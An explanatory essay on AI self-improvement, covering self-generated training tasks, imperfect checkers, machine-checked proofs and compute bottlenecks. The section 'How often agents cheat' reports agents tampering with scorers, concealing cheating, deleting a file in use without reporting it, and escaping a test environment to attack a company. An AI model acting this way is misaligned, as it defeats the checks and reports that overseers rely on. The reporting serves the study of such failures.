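In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, people still supply the problems. A model might attempt a maths problem 16 times while a program checks each final answer against the key. Training then makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so developers need a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. Huxiu describes an early workaround, STaR (2022), which trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reached the right answer. When the model failed, the researchers gave it the answer and had it generate an explanation by working backwards.

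Self-play needs no problem set. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi only by playing against itself. The rules determined the winner, so the grading was exact, and the opponent improved as fast as the player. But people had fixed the rules and the scoring, and AlphaZero could only get better at board games. SPIN (2024) applied the idea to language by training a model to distinguish human-written answers from answers written by its earlier version. The method needs no new human labels, but the model has nothing left to learn once its answers match the human examples.

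Most questions have no rules that decide a winner, so researchers have also tried letting models grade themselves. In one method, a model answers the same question 16 times and is rewarded for agreement. If 12 answers agree, each of them earns 12/16, or 0.75. This helps when the most common answer is usually right, but the model also earns the full reward for giving the same wrong answer 16 times.

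Another method, used in Meta-Rewarding, has a model judge answers and then judge its own judgments. The second judge drifted towards high scores. EURISKO, a 1981 program that could rewrite its own rules, had a similar problem. One of its rules added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, which raised the rule's usefulness score almost to the maximum.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves the tasks. The model writes a short Python program and an input. Python runs the program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs, and otherwise records the output. The same model then has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself, and Python checks the answer. The model gets no reward for writing a task that it always or never solves.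 Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a task it solves a quarter of the time gets 0.75. This pushes the model towards writing tasks it can only just solve.

This training used no human-written problems and raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from 40.2 to 50.4 on maths and coding benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated maths problems. Most of the gain was in maths, although every training task was about code.

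Larger models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Self-sustaining acceleration would need a similar pattern, in which stronger models gain more from each round. But this result compares models of different sizes, not successive generations of one model. All three had also already learned from a huge body of human text, and they are tiny by current standards.

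Later systems have had trouble sustaining such gains. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also had a model generate its own training data from scratch. Liu and colleagues report that the model's performance peaked early and then declined, and that self-play systems often level off or collapse within a few rounds. In a Stanford student report, *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, Wen found that a self-made curriculum collapsed unless training strongly encouraged variety. With that fix and some curated problems mixed in, it worked as well as the curated set.

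AIDE², an automated research system, ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks. The strength of the feedback depends on whether later versions are better at producing the next improvement, but Huxiu notes that nobody has shown this.

### What gets past an imperfect checker

Python rarely makes mistakes about what a program prints, but most checkers do make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are good, and a checker passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It passes 90 of each, so half of what passes is good. If it passes 30% of the bad ones instead, 270 of them get through and only a quarter of the passing work is good. In general,

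share of passing work that is good = g × p ÷ (g × p + (1 − g) × q)

where g is the share of attempts that are good, p is the share of good attempts that pass, and q is the share of bad attempts that pass. The table keeps p at 90%.

| Bad attempts that pass | Good share of passing work, if 10% of attempts are good | Good share of passing work, if 2% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 16% |
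| 1% | 91% | 65% |

If the checker passed every good attempt instead of 90% of them, the 50% figure would rise only to 53%. Rejecting more of the bad attempts helps far more, especially when success is rare. A model that keeps moving on to harder tasks therefore needs a checker that keeps getting stricter.

### Training against the checker

A checker's error rate also changes once a model trains on its verdicts. Suppose 810 of the 900 bad attempts are obviously wrong and never pass, while the other 90 look right and always pass. If the next version of the model copies only what passed, half of its work will be good and half will look right but be wrong. The unchanged checker will then pass every bad attempt instead of one in ten. With each further round, the share of good work shrinks, because the checker still rejects a tenth of it.

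| Rounds of training | Attempts that are good | Bad attempts that pass | All attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 96% |
| 10 | 28% | 100% | 97% |

By the checker's scores the model improves every round, but the true quality of its work peaks after the first.

Random grading mistakes do much less harm than mistakes a model can learn to exploit. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Plesner and colleagues that training keeps most of its benefit when up to 15% of the grades are wrong. It also cites a proof by Rad and colleagues that, on a fixed set of problems, training becomes harmful once a checker passes bad attempts more often than good ones. In one example, the checker starts out passing good attempts more often than bad ones by 80 percentage points, but after one round it passes bad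 attempts more often by 10 points.

Pu and colleagues observed a collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote small Python programs and predicted their output. A strict filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%, even when the only reward was agreement among the model's own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried. In the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the reward still rose to its maximum.

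The researchers then let some of the rejected programs through. When they let in 5%, the agreement reward diverged widely from true accuracy on the training tasks, but test accuracy stayed at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let in 20%, but only 0.4% when they let in 40%. Even then, the average over a broader set of tests remained slightly above its starting value, so a company that watched only its general benchmarks could miss such a collapse. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to large models, and the experiment tested the effect of faulty tasks, not of wrong grades on sound tasks.

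### Why outputs narrow

Even with perfect grading, a model that trains on its own text tends to lose whatever it rarely produces. If it uses an unusual method in 2% of its solutions, and a round of training draws on 100 solutions, there is a 13% chance that none of them uses the method, leaving the next version no examples of it to learn from.

Training a model only on its successful attempts speeds up the loss of unusual methods. Suppose an unusual method accounts for 10% of attempts and works 60% of the time, while the standard method works 90% of the time. After five rounds of training on successes, the unusual method's share falls to 1.4%, even if it is the only one that would solve some later problem. Research depends on unusual ideas, and Si and colleagues found that AI already repeats itself a lot when it generates ideas.

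A broader objection is that a model can't learn anything new from its own text. Liu and colleagues accept that a closed loop adds no new information in the strict sense, but they argue that computation can make hidden structure usable. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, but AlphaZero needed a great many games to learn to play well from them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

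Mathematics is one field where a computer can check an AI's work exactly. It can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Only correct proofs pass, even if just one attempt in ten million succeeds, so extra attempts can only help, and nobody has to read the failures.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which a person might need decades to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks.

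Two months earlier, about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Live Science, their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *From AGI to ASI* lists this result alongside hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many with Lean proofs. In October, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. That refutation came with a Lean proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic posted a separate proof.

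Lean checks only that a proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and Lean doesn't assess which theorems are worth proving. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann Hypothesis in 1859, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis took less guidance. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

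### How much AI research has a cheap check

Some AI research comes close to this, because anyone can time a new program and compare its output with the old one's. AI has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training a model, and improved the design of chip circuits. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring algorithmic efficiency by the training time needed to match GPT-2, which would give every attempt a clear score.

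A better architecture, by contrast, may show its advantage only in a large model, after months of training. If timing a program takes one chip a minute, a cluster of 10,000 chips can grade about 430 million attempts in a month. If a fair test of an architecture takes 1,000 chips for a month, the same cluster can grade only ten, which is very little to learn from even if the grades are perfectly accurate.

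| Research task | How to check the result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program | Time it and compare outputs, in minutes | Rare inputs that give different outputs |
| Fix a crashed training run | Run it again, in minutes to days | Errors that don't cause a crash |
| Improve a training recipe | Train small models, in hours to days | Gains that disappear at full size |
| Design a new architecture | Train a large model, over months | Better designs that nobody could afford to test |
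| Choose a research problem | Finish the project and see | What another problem would have yielded |

When checks are expensive, companies use proxies such as small models and benchmarks. Some bad ideas do well on a proxy, and agents that optimise against it will find more of them. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will improve quickly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic work, in which case the rest could hold back the whole loop. Opinions differ on how large that remainder is. Redwood Research thinks that little AI research is easy to check, while METR expects some frontier work to be cheap to check.

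### How often agents cheat

Timing a program is a sound check only if the agent doesn't tamper with the timer. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

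| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Low rates also add up over a long project. In projects of 40 separate tasks, each as tempting as Gray Swan's, Astra would cheat at least once 27% of the time and Fable 5.2 would do so 81% of the time.

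Cheating can be far more common when an agent can look up the answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises, where success means recovering hidden text. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the exercises honestly. In terms of the filter example, the scorer passed about a fifth of the attempts that had no honest solution. Two earlier audits found cheating in only 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The sternest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

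According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them. So a model that can recognise bad work may still fail to reject its own.

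Cyber exercises reward breaking into systems, so these rates may not apply to AI research. But agents have also tried to manipulate the scorer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Huxiu recommends keeping the evaluator out of reach of the system it evaluates, which limits how much of its own grading a system can safely take over.

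### Does self-verification come before the other abilities?

One reason to rank self-verification above the other candidates is that they all depend on it. An agent needs it to notice a confounded experiment, drop a bad idea early and fix its mistakes over a long project. It also affects how fast AI can learn those skills, because training requires grading the model's work. If better models were better graders, each generation would provide a better training signal for the next, which could sustain acceleration.

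The opposing case is that experiments already provide an outside check. A company doesn't need a model to judge whether a training recipe works, because it can try the recipe and measure the result. AlphaZero never had to judge the quality of its games, because the rules determined the winner. If this is right, AI research is limited by the compute available to run checks, and better judgement would not remove that limit.

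The two positions are compatible if self-verification is mainly a way to save experiments. Suppose the 1,000 attempts in the filter example are research ideas. Testing them all takes ten experiments for every good idea. If the checker that passes 10% of bad ideas screens them first, 180 experiments find 90 good ones, or one for every two experiments. The same chips then yield five times as many good ideas, provided that AI can keep supplying new ones to screen. A perfect checker would make the gain tenfold, which is the most that better checking could achieve. That is less than the almost twelvefold rise in research effort that the earlier calibration required over 16 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

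If only one idea in 50 is good, self-verification can speed up research at most fiftyfold. It helps more as good ideas get rarer, but only because research without it gets slower. To exceed that limit, a company would need a checker so reliable that it could skip the experiment, much as mathematicians can now accept a proof that nobody has read. For a new architecture, the checker would have to predict how a large model would turn out without anyone training it.

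A good checker may not be enough for training either. Liu and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement also requires new information from outside and a model that grows larger or reasons for longer over successive rounds. Such a loop would need more chips every round, and so would not be self-sustaining, unless better algorithms could provide the extra capacity on the chips a company already has.

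## Whether specialised AI researchers would be enough

Some AI research can be checked quickly and cheaply, unlike most work in medicine, law and management. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving AI and stay mediocre at nearly everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, the ability to find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, the ability to do economically valuable work in general. In their model, narrow capability alone can start a self-sustaining acceleration, but it need not spread beyond AI research.

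### Which abilities enter the loop

Separating the two kinds of capability changes one term in the feedback condition:

feedback strength = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of narrow capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on narrow capability)

Acceleration still sustains itself when the total exceeds one. This condition does not require broad capability, because an AI system can find a better training recipe without knowing how to run a hospital.

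Broad abilities accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Cunningham and colleagues capture this with one more term, the percentage change in the response of broad capability to efficiency for each 1% rise in efficiency:

feedback strength + change in the response of broad capability > 1

If feedback strength is 1.3 and the response of broad capability shrinks by 0.5% for every 1% rise in efficiency, the sum is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate then rises by 23%, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by 13%.

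A shortage of data could shrink the response, especially in fields such as healthcare, where results arrive slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term, partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

They also call their clean division a strong simplification. An acceleration limited to easily checked work would cover much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. It could also help in other areas, because a system optimising only for benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn a new job from a few examples during use, which would ease the shortage of data there.

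### Growth spurts

A specialised system might also be good at only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute to a tenth of the original, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to a hundredth of the original brings the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50.

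This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of working time. It weakens the feedback because only part of each gain reaches overall efficiency, and that part shrinks as the improved process uses less compute. The last column of the table applies Cunningham and colleagues' condition for this case, with a direct effect of 0.5. It shows the threshold that the effect of overall efficiency on discovery, through capability, must exceed for acceleration to continue. The threshold would be 0.5 if AI improved both processes equally.

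| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Share of total | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 25 units | 75 | 33% | 3.5 |
| 5 units | 55 | 9% | 15.5 |
| 0.5 units | 50.5 | 1% | 150.5 |

Very strong feedback could start an acceleration, but it would soon end when the process that AI wasn't improving became the limit. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to improve that process too.

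A low limit on how much a process can improve has a similar effect. Suppose AI is improving a kernel, a low-level program that does one of the main calculations on a chip, and the kernel already runs at half its maximum possible speed. AI can at most double that speed, so the total can fall no lower than 75. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, so other parts of AI research must have had much more room to improve.

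### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve shows both the value and the limits of a specialised system. It improves programs that a computer can score. Language models propose changes, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the most promising become starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made a kernel used to train the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

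AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. It can make mathematical discoveries too, such as a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was regularly using the system to design its AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, a job that previously took people months.

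Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, making Gemini's training more efficient also helps AlphaEvolve. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1% efficiency gain equals about three days of ordinary progress. Google also reported how much the programs improved, but not whether later versions of AlphaEvolve were better at improving them.

### Agents that rewrite agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to testing this, because the program it improves is the agent that makes the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with coding tests.

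The Darwin Gödel Machine started with one deliberately simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied the records of its own test attempts, chose a feature to add, and wrote a new version of itself. The system kept every version that could still edit code, because a mediocre agent might lead to a good one later. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages. Useful additions included better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own work.

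In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and the results were worse. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements than the original agent, which was very basic. It does not show that each generation added more than the one before. The underlying language model and the rules for choosing which agents to modify also stayed the same throughout.

The method works because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that recursive improvement in the original system depends on this match between coding skill and skill at self-modification. Getting better at forecasting the weather, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* therefore lets the agent rewrite the improvement procedure too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor,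 which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That measure is closer to what matters for feedback than the agent's own test score.

AIDE², a system built by Weco AI, has had the most direct test. One agent rewrites a second agent's code and grades each new version on AI research tasks with a fixed budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an eight-day run the first agent tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

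The original version kept refining whichever solution was ahead. The final version explored several approaches at once and worked from short summaries instead of its full history. These changes helped on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. On a separate set of kernel-writing tasks, the rate of cheating fell from 55% to 32%, although the grade did not measure it.

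However, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in that run. To find out whether an improved agent would also be a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They gave the rewriting job to the version accepted at step 47 and compared it with the human-built agent, running each three times for 50 steps. Final grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but three runs each are too few to show a difference. More runs would have been too expensive.

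All three systems have narrow goals, but they rely on general-purpose language models trained on text about almost every subject. Their success is evidence that a system with a narrow goal can improve AI, but much weaker evidence that a system with narrow knowledge could.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason to expect bursts of progress from such agents, not a lasting acceleration. The model is the mathematical form of METR's comparison of research to apple-picking, in which agents pick faster than people for the same money but reach only the lower branches:

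apples left = λ × e^(−human picking − agent picking) + (1 − λ) × e^(−human picking)

Here λ is the share of apples the agents can reach, and each picking term is the amount spent multiplied by the rate of picking. Suppose agents can reach half of the apples, humans pick half of the remaining apples for every million dollars spent, and agents pick five times as fast as humans among the apples they can reach.

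| Amount spent | Apples left if only people pick | Apples left if only agents pick |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 84% | 71% |
| $1 million | 50% | 52% |
| $2 million | 25% | 50% |
| $4 million | 6% | 50% |

A company should therefore spend on agents first and then go back to paying people. Each dollar spent on people then yields the same percentage of the remaining discoveries as it did before the agents arrived, so the agents have advanced progress once without permanently speeding it up. A new generation of agents that can make discoveries earlier agents couldn't brings another jump. In practice, the jumps would blur together, because companies release models often and human discoveries lead to new ones that agents can make.

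Early evidence fitted this picture. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-optimised algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Two changes to the NanoGPT speedrun by AI systems saved roughly 1% each, whereas Muon, a human invention, saved 21%. But agents have improved quickly since then, and AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was a hard problem.

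In this model, acceleration can sustain itself only if the apples make the agents taller. Suppose an extra centimetre of reach exposes three new apples, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres. Every centimetre then leads to another 1.2, so each gain is larger than the last. On a sparser part of the tree, with two apples per centimetre, each centimetre leads to only 0.8, and a first centimetre grows to no more than five in total. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, so a stretch without apples could stop them even if there were many higher up.

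Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, but it suggests that a specialised system is most likely to get stuck where the next improvement requires a different kind of idea.

### Many narrow tools or wide knowledge

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI improves through people directing many specialised tools, not through one system improving itself. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes how each tool makes some part of research easier. For example, researchers once had to work out by hand how to correct each new type of neural network during training. Software such as Theano automated that mathematics without any general intelligence and opened the field to far more people.

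Drexler argues that better tools help researchers build still better tools, so the process as a whole improves recursively. He treats coordinating the tools as just another task, and writes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". He expects only a small gain from removing one obstacle, but a revolution from removing all of them.

Such a process could sustain its own acceleration even with people in charge. But the history of useful tools is weak evidence that it would, because research staff and computing power were growing at the same time. Drexler also gives language models a much more general role than his slogan suggests, crediting them with understanding requests, judging results and deciding how to use other tools.

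The case for wide knowledge rests partly on the work that people still do around specialised systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve could search for better programs, but people first had to work out how to judge them. Choosing a research direction also takes taste, and good ideas can come from other fields. For example, one change that made training 8% faster in the NanoGPT speedrun adapted a 2015 design from computer vision.

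Training data may be a bigger obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. To teach a model medicine or law, someone has to create realistic tasks and recognise good answers. A system skilled only in optimisation could speed up the training program but could not judge whether a practice diagnosis was sensible. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that AI could take over this work too, since it lists making and selecting training data as one form of recursive improvement. But a system that did this across many fields would no longer be narrow.

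If most gains in algorithmic efficiency keep coming from small changes, as *From AGI to ASI* finds they have so far, a company could make a lot of progress with specialised tools that never produce a surprising idea.

### A system that can only lower training loss

An AI system might be superhuman at lowering training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, but incompetent at everything else. Such a system could not choose the text, turn the trained model into a useful assistant, or judge whether that assistant gives good medical advice.

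On Drexler's view, a specialised AI research system doesn't need to do every job itself, because the company's staff can do the rest. They give the system text and chips, and it finds cheaper ways to train models. If the same methods also produce a better version of the system, this narrow form of self-improvement can sustain itself without general intelligence. The benefits could still be broad, because predicting text about medicine, law and history well requires some knowledge of all three, and a system built only for AI research could produce models with that knowledge.

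Progress would slow once the staff's part of the work became the limit. Suppose predicting text takes up half of training compute and reinforcement learning takes up the other half. Cutting the compute for prediction by a factor of ten reduces the total only from 100 units to 55, as in the growth-spurt example. To improve reinforcement learning, somebody has to write tasks and grade answers in every field the model should master. The system also can't recognise when a lower loss has stopped making models more useful, so it might keep lowering the loss anyway.

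A specialised system could therefore start an acceleration, but probably could not sustain it for long with a fixed number of staff. Something with wider knowledge would have to take over the rest of the work, and the obvious candidate is the general model that the specialised system had made cheaper to train. A company with such a model would have little reason to keep its AI researchers specialised.

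## One threshold or a gradual blend

When AI takes over the last research tasks that people still do, research might suddenly become much faster, or it might keep speeding up gradually as before. The outcome depends on how much the remaining human work was slowing down the rest.

### The last human step

A research project might have ten essential steps that each take a person the same amount of time. If AI does nine of them almost instantly and a person does the tenth, the project runs about ten times as fast as it would without AI. By Amdahl's law, making AI even better at its nine steps then adds almost nothing. Once AI can also do the tenth step, that limit disappears, and the earlier improvements to the other nine take effect at once. On this view there is a single threshold, and the decisive ability is whichever one AI acquires last.

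The case for a gradual blend uses the same ten steps but starts earlier. When AI takes over a step, people move to the steps that remain, so research speeds up by a factor of 1 divided by the share of work left to people. Research is 1.25 times as fast as it was without AI after two steps, twice as fast after five and five times as fast after eight. AI can also learn the tenth step gradually, because choosing an experiment involves many smaller decisions. Research is 20 times as fast once AI takes over half of those decisions, and 100 times as fast once it takes over nine-tenths.

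*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this gradual decline by assuming that each 1% rise in the level of technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the human share by about 29%, from 10% to 7% and then to 5%. The maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 14 times and then to 20 times, with no sudden jump in the pace of research.

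This possibility matters for safety because a company that watches only for full automation could miss a large acceleration that comes earlier. METR (2026) made this criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report.

### How well one input replaces another

Both arguments assume that extra work on one step can't make up for a shortage of work on another. A more general formula lets this vary. Suppose research needs execution (coding, running and debugging experiments) and judgement (choosing and interpreting them), with equal weight on each:

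output = (½ × execution^ρ + ½ × judgement^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are good substitutes if σ is above one and poor substitutes if it is below one. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes a square-root rule like the one Cotra uses for labour and experiment compute.

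In the table, people supply all the judgement at first, while AI supplies more and more execution. In the last row, AI supplies a thousand times as much judgement too.

| Execution | Judgement | Output with good substitutes (σ = 2) | Output with poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 266 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

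If the abilities substitute well for one another, output rises 266-fold before AI acquires judgement, the last ability, which then multiplies output by less than four. If they substitute poorly, output rises to only twice its original level before AI acquires judgement, then increases 500-fold when it does.

However, that jump also requires AI to supply a huge amount of good judgement at once. If AI at first only doubled the supply, output would go from 2 to about 4, then keep rising as the AI improved. Supporters of a sharp transition can reply that software is easy to copy, so a company with one AI that judges as well as a good researcher soon has thousands. But a thousand copies of the same model may mostly make the same choices, which would add much less than a thousand different researchers.

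### When experiment compute is the limit

An AI that could do everything a researcher does would still need chips for its experiments. If we replace judgement with experiment compute in the formula and hold the supply of chips fixed, the first four rows of the table still apply. Unlimited AI labour would speed up research without limit if σ is 2, but would only double its speed if σ is 0.5. In the second case, removing the last human researcher might change very little.

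Values of σ slightly below one allow a much larger speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case with ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. With equal weights, the formula gives a limit of 2^5, or 32. A hundredfold increase in labour gives only a sixfold speed-up, far below that limit. Compute can therefore be a bottleneck in the economist's sense and still allow a period of very fast progress.

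In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case implies for an AI that perfectly replaces human researchers. They assume that the number of copies a company can run grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency and that everything else stays fixed. The table gives their conditions for explosive growth. In the example, the direct effect of existing ideas on discovery is 0.5, a 1% rise in research effort raises discovery by 0.7%, and labour and compute have equal weight.

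| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Good (σ above 1) | direct effect + effect of effort > 1 | 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, explosive |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | direct effect + labour's weight × effect of effort > 1 | 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, not explosive |
| Poor (σ below 1) | direct effect > 1 | 0.5, not explosive |

When other inputs substitute poorly for compute, scarce compute limits research effort, so growth can be explosive only if existing ideas generate new ones fast enough on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce explosive growth without AI.

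### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first model counts all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute very good substitutes. Their second model counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

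The two results conflict because the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. When compute is measured in calculations, that is how companies would behave if it could replace staff as it got cheaper. But when it is measured in large experiments, they spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because extra staff could not replace it.

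Neither estimate is clearly better. The first has better data, but under its model, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The second depends heavily on an assumption about research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for training that year, though the two figures may define training differently. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect σ. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of frontier experiments as constant.

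Better algorithms might also relieve the shortage, since a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments if each needs less compute. This works if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. It does not help in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where experiments are run near the scale of the frontier model, because the same advance increases the effective compute of both the frontier model and those experiments. Their estimates treat all labour as equally good. An AI with better research taste would learn more from each experiment, which raises the limit even if no amount of labour can replace experiments.

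Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. They pose the question by imagining a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all working on AI.

Such an experiment would probably need a large change in labour or compute. Under the formula, doubling a team's labour while keeping its chips fixed would raise output by 46% with σ at 2 and by 33% with σ at 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in real research. Cutting some teams' experiment compute to a tenth would be more informative, because they would keep 43% of their output with σ at 2 and 18% with σ at 0.5. If a company assigned the cuts at random, the result would not depend on why companies bought more chips in the past. The experiment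 would still be hard to run at the scale of frontier models, where the two estimates disagree most.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

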